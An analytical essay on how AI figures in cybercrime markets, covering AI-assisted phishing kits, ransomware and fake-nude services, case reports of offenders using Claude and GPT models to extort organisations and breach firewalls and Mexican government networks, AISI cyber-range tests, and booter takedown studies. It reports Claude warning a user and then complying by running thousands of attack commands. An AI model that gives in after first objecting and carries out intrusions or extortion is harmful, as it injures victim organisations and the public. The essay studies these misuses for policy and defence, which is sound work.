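Three months before the EvilTokens takedown, Google and the FBI acted against Outsider Enterprise, a phishing-as-a-service business based in China. Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* calls it an "AI-powered cybercrime network." Its customers sent text messages about matters such as unpaid road tolls and parcels, and collected card details on fake websites. Tom's Hardware's *FBI dismantles Chinese phishing service that coached buyers to generate scam sites* gives the price as $88 a week or $200 a month. The FBI links the service to about 3.87 million stolen cards and $1.9 billion in losses since July 2023.

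According to Google's complaint, Outsider gave customers written instructions and a video on how to get Google's own chatbot, Gemini, to write the code for a web page that they could load into the kit. The kit already came with more than 290 templates. Gemini let customers make more variations, which may have been harder for filters to recognise, but customers could use the full service without it.

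*Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* (Mascellino, 2026) uses research by the security company Group-IB to describe the same kit. The article covers the kit's templates, its live connection to the victim's screen and its ways of collecting login codes, but doesn't mention AI. The FBI's $1.9 billion total also counts losses starting in July 2023, about five months before Google released Gemini. Some of those losses therefore cannot involve Gemini, and there is no good estimate of how much of the rest does.

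One way to judge the label "AI-powered" is to consider what each service would offer without AI. WolfGPT would offer nothing, so the label describes its whole function. EvilTokens would still provide stolen mailboxes but would no longer tell customers what to do with them, so the label describes a substantial part of the service. Outsider would lose only a source of extra web pages, so the label describes very little of it. The harm runs in the opposite order, and by far the largest known losses are linked to Outsider, which used AI least.

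Euronews' *Global police operation disrupts AI-powered cybercrime subscription behind $40 million losses* (2026) applies the label "AI-powered" even to RedVDS, whose virtual computers cost $24 a month. Virtual computers can run AI tools, but they can also run other software.

Both sellers and the companies that shut them down have reasons to emphasize AI. Like the victims in Collier and Clayton's account, the companies have an incentive to exaggerate, because a takedown sounds more important if the target is a new kind of threat. Microsoft published two accounts of EvilTokens on the same day. The technical account, *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026), has a subtitle about the false login requests. The announcement, on the page of Microsoft's *Digital Crimes Unit*, is titled "Disrupting EvilTokens: The AI Chatbot Built for Cybercrime." Both descriptions are defensible, but someone who read only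 the second would misunderstand how the break-ins worked.

Outsider also blurs the distinction between buying from a seller and getting help directly from AI. Its customers used a mainstream chatbot themselves, as the direct-help hypothesis predicts, but they did so because a seller had taught them how. AI had not replaced the seller, which still needed its own templates, servers and customer support.

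Revenue is a poor measure of the harm a service does, as Outsider shows. Group-IB found more than 230 buyers in a Telegram group of over 5,000 subscribers. If each had paid $200 a month, the operators would have taken in about $46,000 a month, while the FBI's estimate of losses is equivalent to more than $50 million a month. Spread over 230 buyers, the total losses would be over $8 million per buyer. That is hard to believe, so there were probably many more buyers than Group-IB could count, or the loss estimate is too high. But even if the buyer count and the loss estimate are both badly wrong, the seller's income was probably a tiny fraction of the damage.

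### Sellers who build their products with AI

AI can also help sellers make products that contain no AI. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes someone who used its model Claude to write ransomware and then offered it to other criminals. Anthropic judged that the seller relied on Claude for parts they could not have written alone. Buyers would have received ordinary ransomware, so their attacks might have shown no sign that AI was involved.

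The case seems to count against the marginal-skill hypothesis, because the obstacle was apparently a lack of coding skill, which AI seems to have removed. It is unclear how much harm followed, since Anthropic can examine what a customer asks Claude to write but cannot trace the finished program to its buyers and their victims. The ransomware market already had developers, and the LockBit records suggest that most beginners fail for reasons other than the quality of the ransomware. An additional seller with a mediocre product might mainly take customers from existing sellers, so AI could have helped this seller a great deal while adding almost nothing to crime as a whole.

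EvilTokens is a stronger example, since its harm is better documented. Investigators told Greig that it was largely "vibe coded." Atos also found signs of AI-written code in the toolset that contains Shikamaru. Hughes and colleagues expected vibe coding to produce a glut of poor services, and they may still be right about most of them. But EvilTokens had management dashboards, customer support and over a million dollars in revenue, so AI-written code evidently didn't prevent it from succeeding as a business.

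It is unclear how much the coding help mattered, because the operators may have been able to write the same software more slowly or hire someone to do it. According to Roberts, they were also working on versions for Gmail and for Okta, a company that manages logins, when the police arrived. Faster development could be AI's main contribution to sellers, since each new version reaches every customer at once. Forum posts would show almost no sign of it, because customers discuss what a product does and seldom know how its maker wrote it.

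### Fake nude images

Services that turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude picture are the clearest case of sellers bringing an AI capability to people who could not have used it before. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of such images on the forum 4chan, reports that earlier tools, which swapped one person's face onto another's body, required considerable technical expertise. Newer image generators can do much more, and commercial websites let anyone use them. The study cites the first systematic audit of these sites, in which a team led by Gibson examined 20 that charged for the service.

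A buyer of a fake nude already has the victim's photograph, and the fake image is itself the harm, or the means of it once he shows it to others. As in the market for booters, the buyer has almost nothing left to do, so no later step limits the damage. A buyer of phishing tools still has to fool somebody and then collect the money, and most LockBit affiliates got stuck at some stage. Sellers of fake nudes also mainly increase the number of offenders, because many of their customers would presumably never have learned to use the older tools.

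One forum seller charged about 83 cents a picture in bulk in 2023, so a customer could target everyone he knew for less than the price of a month of BadGPT. Revenue is an even worse measure of harm here than it was for Outsider, because a victim's distress doesn't depend on what someone paid for the picture.

These sellers depend unusually heavily on legitimate companies. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps the technologies behind the images, including AI models, websites, app stores, search engines, advertising platforms, payment processors, developer platforms and other providers that keep the services running. Sellers who want ordinary people as customers have to be visible where those people look, such as in app stores, where a ransomware group could not advertise. The companies that run these places can then remove them.

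The paper's title refers to the weakness of going after sites one at a time. Its map lists types of technology instead of particular businesses so that it will stay useful as the businesses change. The reasoning is sound, since such a website is cheap to replace, while customers cannot easily replace their bank cards or usual search engine. The map shows where companies and governments could act, but not how much a given action would reduce the harm. There is much less evidence on that than there is for booters, whose attacks researchers can count before and after a takedown. Most fake nudes leave no such public trace, because the people who make them may share them privately or not at all.

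Enforcement will probably work best against casual customers. Closing a site removes the easy interface but leaves the models, which people with some skill can run on their own computers. Communities such as those on 4chan also exchange images without using the commercial sites. Sellers can also resell access to commercial AI services, as Storm-2139, a group Microsoft sued, did. A committed offender therefore has alternatives, but someone acting on impulse may give up if the first search finds nothing or the payment fails. Sellers created this market by making the task effortless, so making it slightly harder could remove a good part of the market.

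## Offenders who use AI directly

Some offenders have used AI models to do for themselves what others pay sellers to do. Companies have documented several such cases, and government testers have found that the newest models can take over a protected network without human help. These findings are the best evidence for the direct-help hypothesis, but they are hard to reconcile with the forums, where almost nobody up to mid-2026 reported doing anything similar.

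### An extortionist with 17 victims

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and extort money. The campaign may have affected 17 or more organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

The offender used Claude at every stage. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, helped to collect passwords and move through networks, and disguised malicious programs as ordinary software. It then sorted the stolen records, worked out what each victim might pay and wrote ransom notes that cited the victim's finances. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Because the offender threatened to publish the data instead of locking files, they did not need ransomware or an operator who would take a share of the ransom.

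Anthropic doesn't mention any rented criminal services in its account. However, its reconstruction of the offender's instructions refers to access details that the offender supplied, which could have come from an initial access broker. Anthropic doesn't report whether any victim paid.

The offender was probably not a novice, since they gave Claude a file of preferred attack methods to follow. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, as saying that a sophisticated individual could now do what would once have taken a team. If that describes this case, AI did the work of teammates more than it supplied knowledge the offender lacked, and mainly raised the number of attacks per offender.

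The same Anthropic report contains a better example of AI replacing skill. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at foreign technology companies, in breach of sanctions. They seemed unable to do basic technical tasks or write a professional message without it, whereas earlier workers in the scheme had needed extensive training. But they had government support, and most of their requests were for ordinary programming, which there is little reason for guardrails to block.

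### Six hundred firewalls

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a less skilled offender. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. The offender got into devices that had a login page open to the internet, a weak password and no second login check, and didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls' software.

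AWS rates the offender's own skill as low to medium. The offender could run standard hacking tools but couldn't repair a failed attack or improvise when a network differed from the plan. They used at least two commercial AI services to write software, plan attacks and suggest next steps. In one case they gave an AI service the full layout of a victim's network, along with working passwords, and asked how to get further in. Their other tools were mostly free programs that professional security testers also use. AWS mentions no purchases from criminal sellers.

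The offender copied the complete password databases of several organisations and targeted their backup servers, which is often preparation for a ransomware attack. AWS doesn't report that one followed. The offender's notes record repeated failures against up-to-date systems, after which the offender moved on to easier targets.

AWS believes that a campaign this large would previously have required a bigger and more skilled team. That seems to overstate AI's role in the break-ins, since software could try common passwords on exposed devices long before chatbots existed. AI probably helped more with the next step, making sense of hundreds of stolen configuration files.

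At the average 2026 price of $439, buying access to 600 networks from brokers would have cost about $260,000. The offender saved less than this, because some organisations owned several of the firewalls and much of the access may have been worthless. But the figure suggests that someone who can get into many networks but rarely take control of them could profit by selling the access to ransomware affiliates. Direct use of AI would then increase the supply of a criminal service, and affiliates who had never used AI would benefit.

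### Larger targets in 2026

Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that starting in December 2025, an unknown person used Claude to attack Mexican government agencies and stole a large amount of tax and voter data. Gambit Security investigated the attacks. According to Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic later banned the accounts.

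Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* also relies on Gambit but describes a small group that attacked nine agencies over two and a half months and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as well. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers, so it is unknown how skilled they were beforehand or whether they bought any other services. The case shows that people using mainstream models could do serious damage to a government, but it is much weaker evidence that a beginner could.

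Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds cases from December 2025 to August 2026. CyberScoop reports that AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations in the report. These include campaigns by a politically motivated hacker, by scattered criminals and by a state spy. Anthropic thinks each campaign would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* (Constantin, 2026) describes breaches that took two to three hours and operators who each had dozens of victims.

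The politically motivated hacker used stolen API keys, which let software use an AI model at the key owner's expense. Someone who buys such keys relies on a criminal seller, but only for access to the model. The expertise comes from the model itself, so buying keys is still much closer to getting help directly from AI than subscribing to EvilTokens is.

### Why the cases cannot give a rate

Researchers would need to know how many people tried to use AI for crime to estimate how often it turns a would-be offender into a successful one. The extortionist with 17 victims might have been one of 50 people who attempted something similar that month, or one of 50,000. Anthropic writes that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the company gave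 no broader figures on the scale of misuse.

The choice of cases also distorts which crimes seem important. The 2026 report spends about 37 pages on cyber operations and four on scams and fraud, but forum members used AI far more for spam and romance fraud than for hacking. At least three of the ten case studies in Anthropic's 2025 report involve sellers of AI-written ransomware, stolen card details and false identities, rather than people working alone.

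Companies are also more likely to catch careless offenders. AWS learned so much about the firewall campaign because the offender had left attack plans and victims' data on a publicly accessible server. A more competent offender would have left less to find, so published cases may make offenders who use AI look less skilled than they are.

Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), was more systematic, matching a year of cases to a standard list of attack techniques. According to AI Brief's *Anthropic maps AI-enabled cyber abuse across 832 banned accounts* (2026), 54 of the accounts had used AI for lateral movement. Unless a few people held most of those accounts, several dozen offenders at least attempted this. The number cannot be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many offenders Anthropic missed or how many of the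 54 succeeded.

The cases can't be used to measure uplift either, because the reports describe what offenders did with AI and leave readers to guess what they would have done without it. Without Claude, the extortionist might have joined a ransomware programme and attacked some of the same organisations.

### A hardened network for $168

Capability tests avoid the selection problem because testers record failures as well as successes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks.

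AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. It had stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. With so few runs, its true success rate could be as low as about 78 percent, which would still be high enough to be useful to criminals.

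*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The five hours in Constantin's headline was presumably its fastest run. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The testers told the models to obtain the main administrator's credentials for the research part of the network and gave them no further guidance. The models had to form theories about how the defences worked, test them, and build or repair their own tools. The offender in the firewall campaign failed at this kind of improvisation.

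The conditions were easier than a criminal's would be in several ways:

- AISI had turned off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
- One set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

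The lack of defenders matters a great deal for a large company, whose security staff would have had about 15 hours to notice the attack, but less for a small business with nobody on duty overnight. The network also had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old, forgotten systems that most companies accumulate, so a real network might offer more ways in but also more chances for an attack to go wrong. Zorz notes that a human guiding the model could have improved the results, and that AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

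Another evaluator also found improvement outside AISI's network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63 percent on the easy challenges and 39 percent on the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the "elite" category.

The AISI result matters for criminal markets because it concerns the step between getting access to a network and taking control of it. Brokers sell access cheaply, but much of it is hard to use. If an affiliate could buy access for $439 and pay $168 for a model to take over the network, each attempt would cost $607. With a typical ransom of $20,000, of which the affiliate keeps 80 percent, one success in 26 attempts would cover the cost of all 26. But the affiliate can't buy the version of the model that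 AISI tested, and would still have to make the victim pay.

### The missing trial of novices

A randomised trial could measure how much AI helps a human attacker. Researchers would give some beginners AI and others only the usual alternatives, then compare how many completed an attack on a simulated network. No such trial appears to have been published for cyber attacks.

The closest evidence comes from hacking competitions, where participants look for weaknesses hidden in systems built for the purpose. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) examines competition results and records of how participants worked with AI, which ranged from directing each step to letting an agent work mostly alone. According to the paper, how much AI assistance helps is still unclear. Competitors are also more skilled and motivated than the average booter customer. Heiding's phishing experiment tested how recipients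 reacted to emails, not whether a beginner could carry out a fraud.

Biologists have come closer to the right design. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices who used AI with novices who didn't, with experts, and with AI models working alone. The comparison with AI alone is useful because a novice can make the results worse by ignoring good advice or asking the wrong question. The complaints from beginners on forums suggest this might be a problem in hacking too.

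A cyber trial would need another group to distinguish the help people get directly from AI from the help they could buy from sellers. This group would get a working imitation of a rented criminal service, with instructions and support but no chatbot. If they did as well as the AI group, AI would add little for anyone who could afford the service. If 5 percent of beginners succeeded without help and 15 percent succeeded with AI, researchers would need about 140 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

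### Multiplying expert guesses

Without a trial, researchers can try to calculate the effect of AI from what models can do. Murray and colleagues built a four-factor model to attempt this. They first estimate each factor for a world with little or no AI, using data on past attacks and a review by one expert per scenario.

They then ask how each factor would change if AI reached a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, two standard sets of hacking tasks. The human experts give estimates with ranges, discuss their disagreements and estimate again, while one expert checks the language models' estimates for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies the values together. Thousands of these calculations produce a range of possible damage.

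The numbers below are invented for a ransomware scenario, and only the method comes from Murray and colleagues.

| Factor | Without AI (data and expert review) | With AI (expert guess) | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Offenders | 100 | 120 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per offender per year | 20 | 30 | × 1.5 |
| Chance of success per attempt | 5% | 8% | × 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $550,000 | × 1.1 |
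| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $158 million | × 3.2 |

Suppose the attack has three steps. Without AI, an offender gets into the network 25 percent of the time, takes control of it in 40 percent of those cases, and gets far enough to demand a ransom in 50 percent of the cases that remain. The overall chance of reaching a ransom demand is therefore 5 percent. If AI raises only the first probability, from 25 to 40 percent, the overall chance becomes 8 percent.

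A result like AISI's could also lead an expert to raise the second probability. Doubling it to 80 percent would raise the chance of success to 16 percent and the expected damage to about $317 million. But the test doesn't show what the new probability should be against real companies with defenders, or how many offenders to expect. If an expert expected 300 offenders instead of 120, the $158 million in the table would become $396 million, even with no change in what AI can do.

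All the "with AI" figures in such a model are guesses that experts make with the help of a benchmark score. Murray and colleagues found that language models usually guessed smaller increases than humans did for quantities such as the number of attackers. Since language models supplied the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios, the published increases may be lower than a full panel of humans would have given. The humans could also have been wrong, and no record of actual AI-driven harm is good enough to show which estimates are more accurate.

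The model suggests that AI helps most with getting into systems, running malicious programs and causing the final damage, and that it doesn't consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones. The model also predicts much greater harm once AI can reliably do every task in the two benchmarks. AI systems have improved so much since late 2025 that the model's estimates for 2025 systems are probably too low for today's, if the rest of the method is sound.

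Even perfect estimates would not distinguish offenders who use AI directly from those who go through sellers, because an additional offender counts the same whether they used a chatbot or rented an AI service. To separate the two, Murray and colleagues would have to estimate how many additional offenders came through each route, and how many would have rented an ordinary service if AI hadn't existed.

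### Why forum members did not report these abilities

The forum data collected by Hughes and colleagues end on 10 July 2026. By then offenders had used AI to attack governments and hundreds of firewalls, and a model had carried out a simulated attack from start to finish. Yet beginners on the forums were still complaining that AI was no use to them.

Timing explains part of the gap. AISI first saw a model complete its easier network in April 2026, only three months before the forum data end, and models became able to take over the hardened one later. Criminals also need time to learn about a new capability and fit it into their work.

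The reports from the NCSC are consistent with such a delay. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported on 3 November that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the discovery of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with incidents in several sectors, according to Martin.

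The last two reports can both be true, because the attackers behind the rise were exploiting familiar weaknesses, not the newly discovered flaws. This also limits how much a delay can explain, since forum members didn't have to wait for GPT-6.2 Astra to attempt such attacks. In January, the firewall offender needed only weak passwords and the models available then. During security tests in the summer, models from four leading companies reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as exposed credentials.

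Guardrails probably explain some of their failure to do so. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about four fifths. These are the company's own test requests, so they don't show what share of real offenders would give up. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Guardrails failed to prevent the extortion campaign and the Mexican attacks, so they better explain why few people used AI this way than why nobody on the forums reported doing it.

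Anthropic found no use of its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, in any of its 2026 cyber cases. Better guardrails may have prevented it, or offenders may not yet have needed or obtained these models. Even in the most serious cases, then, criminals were using weaker AI than testers were.

Cost is a weaker explanation. An offender who hopes for a $20,000 ransom can afford to spend $168 several times over. That amount may still put off a teenager who pays a booter $20 a month, or a spammer who earns a few hundred dollars a week. The cost of hardware that can run a capable open-weight model may put them off too.

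Some offenders were certainly using AI out of researchers' sight. The extortion campaign took place while Hughes and colleagues were still collecting their first set of discussions, and the firewall and Mexican attacks happened during the period covered by the extended set, so the general absence of success stories on forums didn't mean that nobody was succeeding. But a few dramatic cases don't imply thousands of hidden ones, because small-time offenders had much to gain from boasting.

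A further explanation, from the marginal-skill hypothesis, is that the forum members had no use for better hacking. Spammers needed visitors, romance fraudsters needed victims who would still trust them, and people with finished software needed customers. This explanation fits their complaints well but fits the firewall campaign only partly, because AI apparently let someone with limited skill attack on a much larger scale, but that person still struggled to get from access to control. GPT-6.2 Astra can now do that step in a laboratory, so the old evidence that offenders get stuck there is a poor guide to what they will do with a comparable model.

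For that step, delay and guardrails seem the most likely explanations for the gap. For fraud and spam, it is more likely that skill was never the main limit. Forum posts from after July 2026 could help test this. If delay is the main reason, beginners should start reporting successful break-ins that they carried out without first buying a criminal service, as capable open models spread.

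## What booter takedowns achieved

Booter takedowns give the best evidence of how much crime falls when a criminal service disappears, which case reports and capability tests cannot show. Police announce the date of each seizure, and researchers can count DDoS attacks because many leave traces on computers the researchers control. Some other crimes are harder to count, because ransomware victims often keep quiet and phishing victims may never notice.

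### Counting attacks

Many booters use reflection attacks. The attacker sends small requests to badly configured computers while pretending to be the victim, so the computers send the victim much larger replies. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre runs about a hundred sensors that imitate these computers and record each intended victim without forwarding any traffic.

*Booting the Booters*, a 2019 study by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, combined the sensor records with the running totals of attacks that booters publish on their own websites. Booters can easily fake these totals. One had started counting at 150,000, and the team dropped another whose figures were regularly multiples of 1,000. But the team found that the totals of the ten busiest booters varied from week to week much as genuine counts do.

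The sensors recorded only a third of the attacks that had probably used reflection in a log from Webstresser, once the largest booter. They recorded 97 percent of the attacks of three common types but only 9 percent of another type. A fall in the sensor counts can therefore mean fewer attacks, or a switch to methods that the sensors rarely detect.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Attacks rise during school holidays and had been growing for years, so a simple comparison of the weeks before and after a seizure would be misleading. An interrupted time series allows for this. Collier and colleagues fitted a model of roughly this form to the weekly counts:

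log(expected attacks) = starting level + trend + month of the year + c × intervention

"Intervention" is 1 in the weeks when a seizure may be having an effect and 0 in all other weeks. The number of attacks in those weeks is exp(c) times the number expected without the seizure. For a set of seizures in December 2018, the estimate of c was −0.393. Since exp(−0.393) is about 0.68, attacks were 32 percent below the expected level.

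The method has no control group, so it can't rule out another cause acting at the same time. The researchers also have to decide when an effect begins and ends, and choosing the dates that best fit the data tends to make the effect look larger and more certain than it was.

Collier and colleagues also added an intervention wherever attacks fell well below their model's predictions, then matched these dips to events in the news. They listed 13 police actions, court cases and similar events in under three years, so a dip could easily have fallen near one by chance. Differences between countries make chance a less likely explanation. After police in several countries arrested Webstresser's alleged administrators in April 2018, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but not significantly in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 percent, presumably in revenge, because Dutch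 police had led the operation.

### A closed forum section and the seizures of 2018

The five significant dips varied a lot in length. The last column of the table below multiplies the size of each dip by its length to show how many weeks' worth of attacks, at the normal rate, would have been prevented.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Length | Weeks of attacks prevented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
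| Sentencing in the vDOS case, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Webstresser seized, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing in the Mirai case and other events, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

Hack Forums was the main place where booters advertised and customers compared them. Its owner closed the booter section and banned the adverts after a phone call with an FBI agent. If the closure caused the whole fall in attacks, that call led to a larger reduction than any of the seizures or court cases. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members before it closed in 2018, far too few to restore the old market.

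But the owner was under pressure for other reasons. Seven weeks earlier, police had arrested two men accused of running vDOS. A week before the closure, an attack using Mirai, a network of infected devices, had cut off Twitter, Netflix and other popular sites. The publicity alone may have frightened customers. The vDOS arrests produced no significant dip of their own, though, which suggests that customers could replace a large booter more easily than the place where they found booters.

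Webstresser supplied attacks to smaller booters, and several of them disappeared when it was taken down, but attack numbers recovered within weeks. Court cases had no consistent effect. Attacks fell sharply after the Mirai sentencing, but other events may have disrupted the market at the same time.

In December 2018 the FBI seized 15 web domains, which took seven working booters offline, and announced the arrest of three operators. Two of the three largest booters closed, and the third ended up with about 60 percent of the market. Attacks started growing again in March 2019, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name.

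*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the same seizures using traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. Requests to the computers used for reflection fell sharply. At one provider, requests of the most important type dropped to about 40 percent of their earlier level. But the study found no significant fall in the traffic reaching victims or in the number of systems under attack. Some of the lost requests may have been searches for usable computers, which could not be distinguished from attacks in the traffic records.

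The two studies may appear to conflict because they used different baselines. Kopp and colleagues compared the 30 or 40 days before the seizures with the same number of days afterwards. The other team estimated that attacks were already 40 percent below trend in the weeks before the seizures, because the October dip lasted until almost the day they happened. A before-and-after comparison would not show a change from 40 percent below trend to 32 percent below as a fall. This also weakens the case that the seizures caused the second dip, because whatever had reduced attacks since October may have continued.

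### Police adverts in search results

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) paid Google to show adverts to young people in the UK who searched for booters, warning them that DDoS attacks were illegal. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds. In the first month, Google displayed them about 12,700 times, and 517 people clicked.

Attacks on UK targets stopped growing for at least six months while attacks elsewhere increased. Collier and colleagues put attacks on the UK and the US on a common scale and measured the slope of each trend. The UK slope fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the advertising campaign, while the US slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Growth in the UK resumed a couple of months after the campaign ended.

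The comparison with the US gives this study an advantage over the takedown studies, because British and American customers used many of the same booters and forums. The team thinks the adverts mainly kept newcomers out. A short message could reach people while they were looking for a booter and correct the common belief that booters are legal. If this is right, it would explain why the effect faded, since new teenagers keep discovering booters and those who did so after June no longer saw the message.

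Later ad campaigns had much less encouraging results. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven campaigns run in the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Norway, Portugal and Sweden in 2021 and 2022. It compared changes in attacks on each country with those in similar countries that had no adverts. Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36 percent in Portugal and rose by 30 percent during one Dutch campaign. Even if no campaign had any effect, seven tests would have about a 30 percent chance of producing at least one "significant" result, so two results in opposite directions are weak evidence of any effect.

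These results are also weak evidence that adverts don't work. In Denmark attacks fell by an estimated 27 percent, but the study's margin of error runs from a fall of about 52 percent to a rise of 12 percent. The adverts could influence only attackers who lived in the country where they ran. Records from one booter suggest that about 48 percent of attacks on Dutch targets come from inside the Netherlands. If a campaign stopped a fifth of those, attacks on the country would fall by about 10 percent, too little for this study to detect.

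Moneva and Leukfeldt suggest that the original British result may not have been due to the adverts alone, because the NCA was also visiting young suspects at home and inviting them to workshops. The adverts, the visits or both could have caused the pause. In Norway, Google suspended the police campaign for allegedly breaking its advertising rules.

### The two waves of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating. US authorities charged six people and British police arrested an 18-year-old. On 5 May 2023 police seized another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had also lost domains in December. Vu and colleagues evaluated both waves. Some of the team had helped the police by testing and ranking booters every week. They also hosted the warning page that replaced the seized sites, so they could record everyone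 who tried to visit.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Never returned | 23 | 0 |
| Returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time from seizure to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from buying a new domain to return | 8 hours | 2 hours |

Most of the returning booters chose a new address that closely resembled the old one and announced it on Telegram. Some gave customers extra days to make up for the interruption. By May, operators could get a new site working within about two hours of buying the domain, though they took longer overall to come back.

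Since returning was this easy, the 23 operators who stayed away had probably decided to quit. One wrote the day after the first wave that the income was risky and unsustainable. Another tried to sell his booter's code, and one offered to work as a cheap freelance programmer. A seizure may also give operators who are tired of the upkeep a good reason to stop. The second wave mostly hit people who had already chosen to come back once, so it is less surprising that all of them returned.

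The operators who returned lost most of their audience. Before the first wave, the seized sites together had 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, while their replacements settled at about 5,000. Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80 to 90 percent, though it works out to about 75 to 80 percent from these rounded figures. After the second wave, the sites that had returned from the first lost another 70 percent of their traffic but recovered it within two weeks.

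Visitors to the warning page took few precautions to hide their identity. Only about 2 percent of visits came through a detectable proxy, a service that hides the user's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. Three quarters of the internet addresses were recorded at only one seized booter, so many customers may not have known of any others. A major directory of booters also closed after the first wave, which made alternatives harder to find.

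### How many attacks the first wave prevented

Vu and colleagues estimated the effect on attacks by fitting an interrupted time series model to each of four sources: the Cambridge sensors, a separate set called AmpPot, alerts from customers of the network security company NETSCOUT, and the booters' own totals. For the Cambridge sensors, the estimate of c in the first wave was −0.4991. Since exp(−0.4991) is about 0.61, attacks were 39 percent below the expected level.

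| Source | First wave (95% range) | Second wave | Christmas 2021, no seizures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cambridge sensors | −39% (−62% to −3%) | +27%, not significant | −37% |
| AmpPot sensors | −43% (−63% to −13%) | −33%, not significant | +24%, not significant |
| NETSCOUT, attacks of the type used for reflection | −16% (−26% to −4%) | +3%, not significant | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | −13% (−20% to −5%) | 0%, not significant | −9%, not significant |

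The effect lasted about six weeks at most. A 39 percent fall over six weeks prevents about 2.4 normal weeks of attacks, or 4.5 percent of a year's total. The estimate based on the booters' own totals is only about 0.8 weeks. If every seizure worked as well as the larger estimate, police would need almost nine a year to keep attacks down permanently. The second wave suggests that later seizures may have much less effect.

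All four sources show a significant fall in attacks after the first wave, so a fault in one set of sensors is unlikely to explain it. Their estimates of the size of the fall differ partly because they measure different things. NETSCOUT's data cover only alerts of medium or high severity, so they would miss many of the short, weak attacks typical of booters. The booters claimed about 55 million attacks a week before the seizures, more than a thousand times as many as the Cambridge sensors recorded. The booters may have been exaggerating or counting much smaller events, so their totals are more useful for tracking changes over time than for estimating the number of attacks.

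NETSCOUT also tracks direct attacks, which do not rely on reflection, and these did not fall significantly after the first wave. This supports the view that the seizures affected booters in particular, since booters rely heavily on reflection. It also means that the overall DDoS problem changed less than the sensor counts suggest.

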